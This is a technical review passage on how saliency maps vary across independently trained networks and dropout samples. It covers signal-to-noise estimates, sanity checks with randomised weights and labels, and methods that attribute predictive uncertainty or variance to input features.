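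The corrected ratio also indicates how similar two networks' maps are. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones, averages about R²/(1 + R²). The formula gives between 0.13 and 0.24 for plain gradients, and 0.03 for SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

Pure noise scores much higher than 0.18 when maps have no negative values. The standard version of Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Applying this step to 30 maps of normally distributed noise gives every pixel a positive mean and raises the ratio to about 0.71. If Woerl and colleagues used this version, Grad-CAM's 0.816 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of agreement. Its scores of 2.4 and 3.2 on Imagenette are well above what noise would produce, but they describe a coarse map. A standard ResNet reduces a 128 × 128 image to a 4 × 4 grid by its last convolutional layer, so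 networks that agree on a cell may still disagree about the pixels inside it.

### Width, depth and the starting weights

To find out how a network's design affects the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's width. One would expect this if a wide network averages over many partly independent paths, as an ensemble averages over networks.

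Adding layers lowered the ratio, and adding ReLU units or max-pooling lowered it sharply. The simplest linear networks had by far the highest ratios. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so all the training data help determine it, whereas a network with ReLU units can have a different gradient in each region. Woerl and colleagues could not tell whether nonlinearity amplifies small numerical differences or allows training to end in different local minima.

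The optimiser made a difference too. The researchers had trained the main networks with Adam, on a schedule designed for speed. To check that this schedule was not causing the noise, they repeated the ResNet18 experiment on Imagenette with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.79. They call these values similar, but the noise variance relative to the squared signal fell by almost half. Noise still exceeded signal, so the main finding stands.

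Although the paper's title refers to initialisation noise, Woerl and colleagues use the term for all training randomness. To isolate the initial weights, they trained ResNet18 networks that all started from the same ones. The ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights varied. (They do not name the dataset, and 0.694 matches neither of ResNet18's plain-gradient scores in the table.)

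These two ratios allow a rough estimate of how much the starting weights matter. When all networks share a start, its effect on the map is the same in each of them, so it counts as signal instead of noise. If varying starts account for a share b of the total variance, then

(0.694² + b) / (1 − b) = 0.830²

and b is about 0.12. The other 88% would come from the order of the images and other random choices during training. The estimate assumes that the shared start was a typical one. It is consistent with the small differences between sources of randomness that Apicella and colleagues found on images. With very little data, the starting weights can matter more. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), the features with the highest gradients overlapped more between networks with the same initial weights and different training samples than between networks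 with different seeds and the same samples.

Some of the noise may also come from the choice of output. Woerl and colleagues take the gradient of a single logit, and this gradient can differ even between networks with identical probabilities. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits would remove this source of noise.

### Averaging many networks or smoothing one

Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of tens of independently trained networks. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of networks and leaves the signal unchanged. By their calculation, averaging 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 raises it about 7-fold, which brings the ratio well above 1 for every method.

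For most methods this holds even after the correction for finite samples. The exception is SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where averaging 30 maps raises a true ratio of 0.17 to only about 0.95. Reaching a ratio of 2 there would take about 130 networks, compared with about 26 for plain gradients.

Training so many networks takes a lot of computation. Ye and Farnia (2024) studied SmoothGrad, an alternative that needs only one network, in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map. The plain gradient maps shared about 57 of these pixels on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Smoothing raised the number to about 109. The structural similarity between the maps, which is 1 for identical images, rose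 from 0.163 to 0.227.

Smoothing helps, but the maps still differ a great deal. Smoothing also changes what the map explains, because the smoothed map is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. Ye and Farnia prove that the difference between smoothed and plain maps is at most proportional to the amount of noise, and the difference also grew with noise in their experiments. With enough noise, the original image would hardly affect its noisy copies, so the map would be stable but nearly the same for every image. Smoothing integrated gradients did not raise the ratio for any architecture in Woerl and colleagues' results on Imagenette, although they tested the two methods on different subsets of images.

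Grouping pixels into regions is another way to get more stable results. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations were stable across training seeds for two architectures, even though individual attribution maps can vary.

### Transformers and pretrained networks

Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, to future work. Ye and Farnia included one, Swin-T, in a comparison of networks already trained on ImageNet. Its gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.095 with those of ResNet50 and 0.201 with those of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. The second figure is higher than the 0.150 between two ResNet50 networks with different training procedures, so attention alone does not explain the differences.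 The variation in Swin-T's maps between seeds cannot be measured from this comparison, because it included only one Swin-T network.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied transformers with patch decoding, which applies the network's final classification layer to the internal representation of each patch to produce a map of class scores. For a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, the score was higher on the object than on the background in 98.4% of images. The figure was 6.4% for a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In controlled experiments, the task and the data influenced whether a training run produced a normal or an inverted map, but did not fully determine it.

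Averaging normal and inverted maps could produce an almost flat map. However, patch decoding depends on internal representations rather than gradients, so gradient maps may not split into normal and inverted ones.

Starting from pretrained weights doesn't remove the variation either. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model for each of several tasks. The seed controlled the order of the data, the dropout masks and the initial weights of the classification layer. They selected equally accurate copies, used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word, and correlated each copy's scores with the average scores of the other copies. Leaving the copy out of the average prevents its own noise from inflating the correlation.

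In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", the name determined the class, and the correlations were close to 1. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class the correlations fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every test sentence correctly. An absent word cannot receive a score, so there was no obvious word on which the models' scores would match. The variation therefore depends on the evidence in the input as well as on the network. Woerl and colleagues also found that the ratio differed between classes of images, and that these differences were unrelated to how well the networks predicted each class.

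### Explaining a network or learning about the data

How much this variation matters depends on the purpose of the map. A saliency map describes the network that produced it, so it isn't wrong just because another network would give a different map. Suppose one of 30 networks relies on a watermark and the others ignore it. The mean map gives the watermark only a thirtieth of its score in that network's map, which is reasonable for learning about the objects in the photographs. But if that network is the one in use, a developer needs its individual map.

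Woerl and colleagues mainly want to learn about the data rather than the classifier. In their example, researchers train a classifier to predict from tissue images whether a therapy will work, then use saliency maps to find which visible features predict success. Variation caused by the classifier's initial weights or the order of its training images is unrelated to the disease. Woerl and colleagues conclude that a single map must at least sometimes be incomplete. For instance, if either of two tissue features is enough to predict the outcome, each network may use only one, and its map may describe that network correctly but omit the other feature.

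*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values. When two features are correlated and a model uses only one, one way of computing the values gives the unused feature zero, while another gives it credit for the information it carries. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and find that one method works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Ye and Farnia likewise recommend faithful maps for debugging and stable ones for discovery.

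Averaging over seeds removes only one obstacle to learning about the data, the variation between training runs. Woerl and colleagues kept the dataset and training settings fixed and averaged within one architecture at a time, so any bias that all the networks share stays in the mean map.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied what makes AI-generated images look authentic to people. They froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained ten new output modules for each to predict people's ratings of 1,367 images, varying both the seed and the data split. Within each architecture, the Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. Part of this agreement arises because all ten versions used the same frozen features.

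The two VGG networks had some of the most stable maps, with correlations of 0.99. But once Re Depaolini and Hasson accounted for ratings of image quality, the networks' predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.03 with authenticity. Their maps therefore showed what made an image look well made rather than real.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the ten maps within each architecture and compared the averages between architectures. Agreement was much lower than within architectures, and the correlations were mostly near zero for a method that masks parts of the image. Combining the predictions of all 60 networks gave a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture. It is harder to establish whether the combined maps are also better, because people rated whole images and did not mark the parts that influenced them.

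## Four uncertainty methods compared, and tests with randomised weights and labels

Woerl and colleagues compared saliency methods with only one source of randomness, the training run. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro varied both the method and the source of randomness, combining three explanation methods with four kinds of stochastic model. They concluded that guided backpropagation gives the most certain explanations. But a method can also give steady maps because it depends only weakly on what the network has learned. The same two researchers partly addressed this objection in a companion paper, where they tested whether the saliency spread grows when they destroy what a network has learned.

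### Eight combinations on images and eight on house prices

The four stochastic models were deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and Flipout. Flipout trains a network with normally distributed weights and draws different weights for different examples in a batch, which makes training more stable.

For images, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used CIFAR-10 and FER+, a set of face photographs labelled with eight expressions. They trained a small convolutional network on each dataset and computed maps by guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. For tabular data, they trained a network with four fully connected layers on California Housing, which lists house prices with eight features such as location and median income. They compared guided backpropagation with LIME on this dataset only, because LIME took too much computation for the images. They did not test the plain gradient,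 so their results don't establish whether the extra rule in guided backpropagation lowers the spread.

The evidence for their conclusion is mainly visual. On pictures of a truck and a surprised face, guided backpropagation had a high mean and a low standard deviation in the relevant regions, while integrated gradients were scattered and noisier. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro kept this conclusion in the version they presented at a 2025 workshop of the CVPR computer-vision conference.

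The two standard deviations are in different units, however. Integrated gradients multiply an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and guided backpropagation does not. The coefficient of variation would remove the units, but not if the code follows the printed formula, which lacks the square root. (The missing root does not change the order of the pixels within a spread map.)

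The housing results come from a single data point. LIME had lower mean scores than guided backpropagation and a slightly higher coefficient of variation for several features, especially with the ensemble and DropConnect. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro interpret the lower means as a sign that the sampled models disagree. But a low mean can also come from models that agree on a low score, or from a method that scores on a smaller scale. LIME also draws random inputs around the data point, and this sampling can add variation unrelated to the model.

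### Pixel insertion and deletion

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro measured map quality with two existing tests that change an image pixel by pixel. Pixel deletion, which resembles the pixel-flipping test of Bykov and colleagues, removes the pixels with the highest saliency first. The class score should fall quickly if the map is good, so a small area under the score curve is better. Pixel insertion starts from a noisy image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map should make the class score rise quickly, so a large area is better.

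They ran both tests twice, ranking the pixels once by mean saliency and once by saliency spread. The table gives averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, calculated from the published score for each class.

| Stochastic model | Explanation | Insertion, by mean | Insertion, by spread | Deletion, by mean | Deletion, by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Guided backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
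| Ensemble | Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | Guided backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| DropConnect | Guided backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DropConnect | Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Flipout | Guided backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flipout | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

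With the mean map, guided backpropagation scored better than integrated gradients on deletion for all four models but worse on insertion for all four, so it was not better overall.

More surprisingly, the spread ranks pixels almost as well as the mean. For trucks, with an ensemble and guided backpropagation, ranking by the spread instead of the mean lowered the insertion score from 0.80 to 0.78, which is slightly worse, and the deletion score from 0.62 to 0.59, which is slightly better. On FER+, the same combination averaged 0.30 on insertion with either map. On deletion, it averaged 0.33 with the mean and 0.32 with the spread.

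The two maps can have similar areas without ranking the pixels similarly, because two uninformative rankings would also score alike. A random ranking should give equal insertion and deletion areas, because deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as inserting a random 70%. This assumes that both tests fill missing pixels in the same way, and the paper does not specify what replaces a deleted pixel. On that assumption, the ensemble's maps look no better than random order on CIFAR-10, since their average insertion scores are no higher than their deletion scores. For the other three models, insertion exceeds deletion by 0.2 to 0.3 whichever map ranks the pixels, so both the mean and the spread appear to find influential pixels.

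This conflicts with the visual evidence. If relevant pixels usually had a high mean and a low spread, ranking by spread would put them last and score worse than a random order. It seems more likely that, for most images, the spread is large where the mean is large.

There are simple reasons to expect the spread map to resemble the mean map. Suppose the sampled models produce maps with the same pattern but different overall strengths, so that model t gives pixel i the score aₜmᵢ. The standard deviation at pixel i is then |mᵢ| times the standard deviation of the aₜ, so the spread map has the same pattern as the mean map, apart from signs. Dropout on the weights of a linear model has the same effect. With integrated gradients, a pixel's distance from the baseline multiplies both its mean and its spread.

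Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro could test this directly by correlating the mean and spread maps, or by checking whether the spread still contains information among pixels with the same mean. Insertion and deletion cannot test this because they measure importance, so a spread map could predict perfectly where the importance scores are unreliable and still do badly on both.

The results on FER+ were erratic. With Flipout, the class score sometimes rose as relevant pixels were removed. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset, on which the network often predicted the wrong expression.

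### The predicted class or the true class

Because of these wrong predictions, it matters which output is differentiated. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro normally use the output for the predicted class, but on FER+ they also tried the true class. They expected the two choices to differ only for samples that predict the wrong class, which implies that they differentiate the output for the class each sample predicts.

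Using each sample's own prediction mixes explanations of different outputs. Suppose that seven of ten dropout passes classify a face as surprised and three as happy, and that in every pass a pixel near the mouth has a gradient of 1 for the surprise score and −1 for the happiness score. If each pass's gradient is taken for the class it predicts, the ten values are seven 1s and three −1s, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92. If every gradient is taken for surprise, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the spread in the first case comes entirely from switching between outputs.

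Choosing the true class for every sample removes this problem, but the true class of a new image is unknown. The true-class gradient shows what would raise that class's score in the network as trained, so Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro overstate when they say the map shows where the network should have looked. If the network has learned to associate surprise with the background, its map for surprise will highlight the background. For new images, a practical rule is to explain the class with the highest average probability across all samples. Black and colleagues did something similar by taking every gradient towards the majority class.

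In the experiment, the choice changed the integrated gradients slightly and the guided backpropagation maps even less. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that most samples predicted the true class, in which case the two maps would be nearly the same. That would not explain why guided backpropagation changed less. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offer another reason in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They used VGG-16 to compute maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The plain gradient maps differed far more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps, which hardly changed.

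### Why guided backpropagation may look certain

An explanation method that did not use the weights would give the same map for every sampled network, so the spread would be zero however much the networks' predictions differed. An edge detector is one such method, since it finds sharp transitions in an image without using any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that guided backpropagation maps look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

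"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the maps before and after. On Inception v3, a large image classifier, the plain gradient changed, but guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomised, because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

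In the label test, a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. Guided backpropagation's maps changed, but on handwritten digits they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

Nie and colleagues explain how this can happen in a network with one layer of random filters, ReLU units and a random output layer. For each patch of the image, the map adds up the filters that are active on that patch, each multiplied by its output weight. An active filter tends to resemble the patch. In the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the sum averages to zero and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation drops the terms with negative weights, so the resemblances add up and the map approximately reproduces the image.

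If all weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, a patch's strength in the guided backpropagation map has a coefficient of variation of about 3/√N across random networks, where N is the number of filters. With 256 filters, this is 0.19, though single pixels vary more. For the plain gradient, the mean strength is zero, so the coefficient is undefined. Different untrained networks could therefore give fairly consistent guided backpropagation maps.

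Trained networks behave somewhat differently. In VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers removed much of the background from the map, and the early layers mattered most. Randomising only the fully connected layers hardly changed the map. The effect also depends on each filter covering only a small patch. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a poorer picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The objection is therefore much stronger for the photographs than for the housing data.

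Later studies defended guided backpropagation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. Regions that strongly activate those layers are likely to still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation also identified influential regions better than plain or integrated gradients did.

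Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are randomised. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, and every method they tested responded to the weights to some degree.

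Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights, but it depends only weakly on the later layers and on the chosen class. This makes a low spread ambiguous, because two networks with similar early filters could use them to make different predictions and still have similar guided backpropagation maps.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye adapted the two tests of Adebayo and colleagues to the saliency spread. They reason that a network that has lost information should have more uncertain explanations. In the weight test, the spread should increase as they randomise more layers, starting at the input. In the label test, the spread should be larger for a model trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on true ones.

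On California Housing, they compared the size of the standard deviation directly, with these results:

| Stochastic model | Guided backpropagation, weights | Guided backpropagation, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |

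Only the ensemble passed every test, although counting its LIME result as a pass is lenient. The spread rose and then stayed constant instead of continuing to grow as more layers became random. Flipout's spread consistently fell as the weights became random.

The paper's conclusion that dropout and ensembles always pass contradicts these results, in which dropout failed two of the four tests. The abstract of Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also reports that ensembles pass with integrated gradients, but the summary of results includes no test of that combination.

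The ensemble may have succeeded more because of the test's design than because of the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Each member is a separate network and presumably received its own random weights, which made the members differ more. A dropout model has only one set of weights, so even after randomisation all passes share the same weights and differ only in their masks. There is therefore no particular reason for the spread to grow.

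The housing experiments also applied dropout, DropConnect and Flipout only to the last layer. Let hₖ be the gradient of the last hidden layer's unit k with respect to a given feature, and let τₖ be the standard deviation of that unit's output weight under Flipout. For a plain gradient, the variance across samples is

Σₖ τₖ² hₖ²

Randomising an earlier layer changes only the hₖ. If the new weights are smaller than the trained ones, the hₖ tend to shrink and the spread falls, even though the network has become useless. Guided backpropagation drops some of the terms, but its spread shrinks in the same way. This shrinkage could explain the Flipout result.

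Even for an ensemble, the test result depends on the size of the random weights. Suppose two trained networks have gradients of 2.0 and 2.2 for a feature, and randomisation changes these to 0.05 and −0.05. The gradients now differ in sign, but their standard deviation has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. The coefficient of variation would detect the change, since the mean has fallen to zero. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two ways of drawing random weights, but Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the choice can affect the results.

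The label test has a similar weakness. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye expect a network trained on shuffled labels to overfit. But the housing network, with layers of 8, 8, 8 and 1 units, has only 225 weights and biases, too few to memorise thousands of shuffled prices. Trained on them, it would probably predict roughly the average price for every input. Its gradients would then be close to zero, and their spread could also be small.

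### Image similarity on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested only dropout, at a rate of 0.5. They changed the criterion for passing from a growth in the spread to a fall in the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients passed both tests.

Randomising the weights, starting from the input side, made the guided backpropagation maps noisier and reduced the similarity of the mean map to about 0.1. This is evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. It does not necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues, because this order destroys the early layers first, and the maps depend most on those layers.

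The integrated gradients maps became almost blank, so the spread map in the paper's example faded, contrary to the stated expectation that the spread would increase. This combination would have failed the criterion used for the housing data. It passed only because a blank map looks different from the original.

The label test gave these similarities between the maps of a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels:

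| Explanation | Mean map | Spread map |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compare these values with the maximum of 1 and count all of them as passes. A better comparison would be with a second network trained on the true labels, because retraining alone can change a map a great deal. For example, the plain gradient maps of Ye and Farnia's two ResNet50 networks, both trained on correct labels, had a similarity of only 0.163. That figure comes from larger photographs and a different method, so it is not a baseline for these values, but it shows how far similarity can fall without false labels. Without a baseline, even 0.252 might reflect ordinary training randomness.

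The value of 0.894 is the hardest to accept as a pass. At face value, it means that the spread map of integrated gradients hardly changed when the labels were randomised, so a user who relied on the map to warn of a badly trained network would have seen almost the same picture.

The similarity score itself may be partly responsible. Binder and colleagues show how it behaves for unrelated maps. For two uncorrelated patches with equal means and standard deviations a and b, the score is

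C / (a² + b² + C)

where C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for maps that run from 0 to 1. If a and b are both 0.1, the similarity is 0.04. If they are both 0.01, it is 0.82, although the patches are just as unrelated. Faint maps therefore score as similar and noisy maps as different. The spread map of integrated gradients may have scored 0.894 because it hardly changed or because it was faint, and the number alone cannot distinguish the two.

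Noise causes the opposite problem, since noisier maps can lower a method's similarity score whether or not the method responds meaningfully to the weights. When Hedström and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the input, the scores of gradient-based methods rose considerably, while the score of guided backpropagation barely changed. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using such tests only to establish whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

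### What a pass proves

A pass on the housing data shows that the spread increased after one kind of randomisation. A quantity unrelated to uncertainty could also pass. For example, if the random weights were larger than the trained ones, the average size of the gradients would increase and pass the weight test, even for a single network, which has no spread.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye assume that a correct explanation should have low uncertainty and a wrong one high. But the plain gradient of a random network is still that network's exact gradient, so the map describes the network as correctly as before. It is useless only for learning about the data, such as house prices or photographs. A spread that stays low after randomisation is therefore a fault only if users take it as a guide to the data.

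The tests also use far more damage than a user is likely to encounter. The error rate of a network with random weights already shows that it doesn't work, without a saliency map. It is harder to recognise an uncertain explanation from a network that predicts well. Binder and colleagues make a similar criticism of the original weight test, which they consider unrelated to any practical use of a well-trained model.

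A milder test would be to train models on progressively smaller subsets of the data, with correct labels. If the spread measures model uncertainty, it should generally grow as the data shrink. The test would compare both the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, with retrained networks as a baseline. It would also suit dropout better, because it would check whether the spread across dropout passes changes with the amount of data, which Osband and colleagues doubted.

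Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye aimed to show that the tests work, not to give a final verdict on any method, and they take the mixture of passes and failures as evidence that the tests do work. But the mixture shows only that the tests give different results for different methods, which doesn't establish that they can tell good uncertainty estimates from bad ones. Hedström and colleagues examined this problem for the original weight test and two revised versions by checking whether the results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The three tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

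## Attributing the variance of a prediction to input features

The saliency spread shows how much each feature's saliency varies between models. Uncertainty attribution instead aims to show which features make a prediction uncertain, though its maps can look much like spread maps. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye treat the two as different concepts, whereas *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, by Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, equates them under certain conditions. The two quantities are mathematically related, but one can be large where the other is zero.

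### The gradient of the prediction variance

Let f(t) be the output of model t for the input x, and f̄ the average output. The prediction variance is

V = (1/T) Σₜ (f(t) − f̄)²

Differentiating with respect to xᵢ turns each square into twice the deviation times its derivative. The derivative of f(t) − f̄ is gᵢ(t) − mᵢ, the deviation of the gradient from its mean, so

∂V/∂xᵢ = (2/T) Σₜ (f(t) − f̄)(gᵢ(t) − mᵢ) = 2 Cov(f, gᵢ)

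The saliency spread, expressed as a variance, is vᵢ = Cov(gᵢ, gᵢ). If all models give the same output, the gradient of V is zero however much their gradients differ, as in the Gaussian process at its one observation. The spread and the gradient of V can also both be zero when the models' predictions differ. For example, the functions x and x + 10 have a prediction variance of 25 at every input, but their gradients are identical.

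In ReLU networks, a simple formula connects the two quantities. As long as no unit switches on or off, changing xᵢ by δ changes each output by δgᵢ(t), and the prediction variance becomes

V + 2δ Cov(f, gᵢ) + δ² vᵢ

Suppose two models have outputs 3 and 1 and gradients 1 and −1. Then V, the covariance between output and gradient, and vᵢ all equal 1. Lowering the feature by 1 brings both outputs to 2 and removes the variance, while raising it by 1 gives outputs of 4 and 0 and a variance of 4. The gradient of V describes the effect of small changes, and the saliency spread dominates for large ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for piecewise linear models, the matrix of second derivatives of V is twice the covariance matrix of the gradients.

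An early method used the gradient of the prediction's standard deviation, √V. By the chain rule, its component for feature i is Cov(f, gᵢ)/√V = ρᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the feature's saliency across models and ρᵢ is the correlation between the output f and the gradient gᵢ. Since |ρᵢ| ≤ 1, the magnitude of this component is at most sᵢ. If √V is highly sensitive to a feature, sᵢ must therefore be large, but a large sᵢ does not imply high sensitivity.

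Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed this gradient separately for model uncertainty and for noise in the data, then averaged its absolute value over the test set. They tried it on 500 points from y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3|cos(x₂/2)|ε, where ε is random noise. Model uncertainty was sensitive to x₁, which determines the shape of the function, while the noise estimate was sensitive to x₂, which determines the noise level. In a dataset on ship propulsion, the temperature and pressure of the air entering a compressor were the same in every record. They hardly affected the prediction, but the model uncertainty was highly sensitive to them, which is reasonable because the data contained no examples of how the output changes when they vary.

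### Passing the uncertainty back to the pixels

Besides variance, a common measure of uncertainty for classifiers is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides entropy among the features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends this approach to several dependent outputs, and lists related methods that attribute prediction variance or the width of prediction intervals. Maps of entropy, variance and interval width measure different things, even when they use the same model.

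Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, also use entropy. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities of five separately trained networks. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the model uncertainty. Their method, UA-Backprop, works backwards from this number:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes, since entropy is a sum with one term per class.
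2. In each network, pass each class's part on to the logits, using weights that sum to 1.
3. Compute a saliency map for each logit, rescale it to sum to 1, and multiply it by the logit's part of the uncertainty.
4. Add up the maps of all logits and average over the networks.

The values in the final map sum to the uncertainty, a property that Wang and colleagues call completeness. Rescaling guarantees this whatever maps are used in step 3, even random ones, so completeness is not evidence that the final map is correct.

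Step 3 also measures how important a pixel is to a logit, which is different from how much the networks disagree about that pixel. Suppose one network computes a logit as 10x₁ + x₂ and another as 10x₁ − x₂, and the only other logit is always zero. The networks differ only in their use of x₂, but at the point (1, 1), x₁ receives the larger share of the uncertainty because it matters more to the logit in both networks.

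Wang and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model uncertainty fell. The test comes from *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, in which Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) found that standard methods such as integrated gradients adapt poorly to measures of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used the most uncertain images from four datasets and blurred up to 2% or 5% of the pixels. The largest reduction in each of these eight settings averaged 61% for UA-Backprop and 54% for the plain gradient of the uncertainty. UA-Backprop had the best average of the eight methods but came first in only one setting. With 2% of pixels blurred, random maps reduced the uncertainty by only 1% to 2% on two of the datasets, so even the plain gradient locates influential pixels.

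Another test used images in which the source of the added uncertainty was known. The researchers replaced a 10 × 10 patch of each image with the patch at the same position in a training image, kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most, and looked for the patch with the highest average attribution. It counted as a match if its overlap with the replaced patch exceeded half of their combined area. On average over three datasets, UA-Backprop found the replaced patch in 26% of images and the plain gradient found it in 11%. FullGrad, the saliency method used in step 3, found it in 23% when applied directly to the uncertainty, so most of the improvement over the plain gradient may come from FullGrad.

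Wang and colleagues used the maps to reweight a network's internal features and retrained it on small datasets. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.4%. But as they describe the procedure, the weights for a 32 × 32 image would average less than 0.001 and be multiplied by 0.2, so a typical feature would change by about 0.02%. That seems too little to explain the improvement.

### Attributions that sum to the output

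Some attribution methods divide the whole output among the features, and their attributions also divide the prediction variance. Let aᵢ(t) be the attribution of feature i in model t, and suppose that the attributions of each model sum to f(t). The deviation of the output from its mean is then the sum of the deviations of the attributions. Squaring this sum gives one product for each pair of features, and averaging over the models turns the products into covariances:

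V = Σᵢ Var(aᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of different features. It can be negative and cancel the first sum completely. This happens with the two linear models 3x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (1, 1), when each feature's attribution is its weight times its input.

| | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | −1 | 2 |
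| Second model | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Variance | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The covariance between the attributions is −4, so V = 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. The models agree exactly on the prediction, although both features have a large saliency spread. The variance of an attribution is the uncertainty that its feature would cause alone, and in this example the two features offset each other. If x₂ were zero, the outputs would be 3 and −1, with a variance of 4.

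Investors face the same problem when they ask how much each asset contributes to the variance of a portfolio. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, derived a simple answer from Shapley values. Adding feature i first contributes Var(aᵢ), while adding it last contributes Var(aᵢ) plus twice its covariances with all the others. Over all possible orders, each other feature comes before i half the time, so the average contribution is

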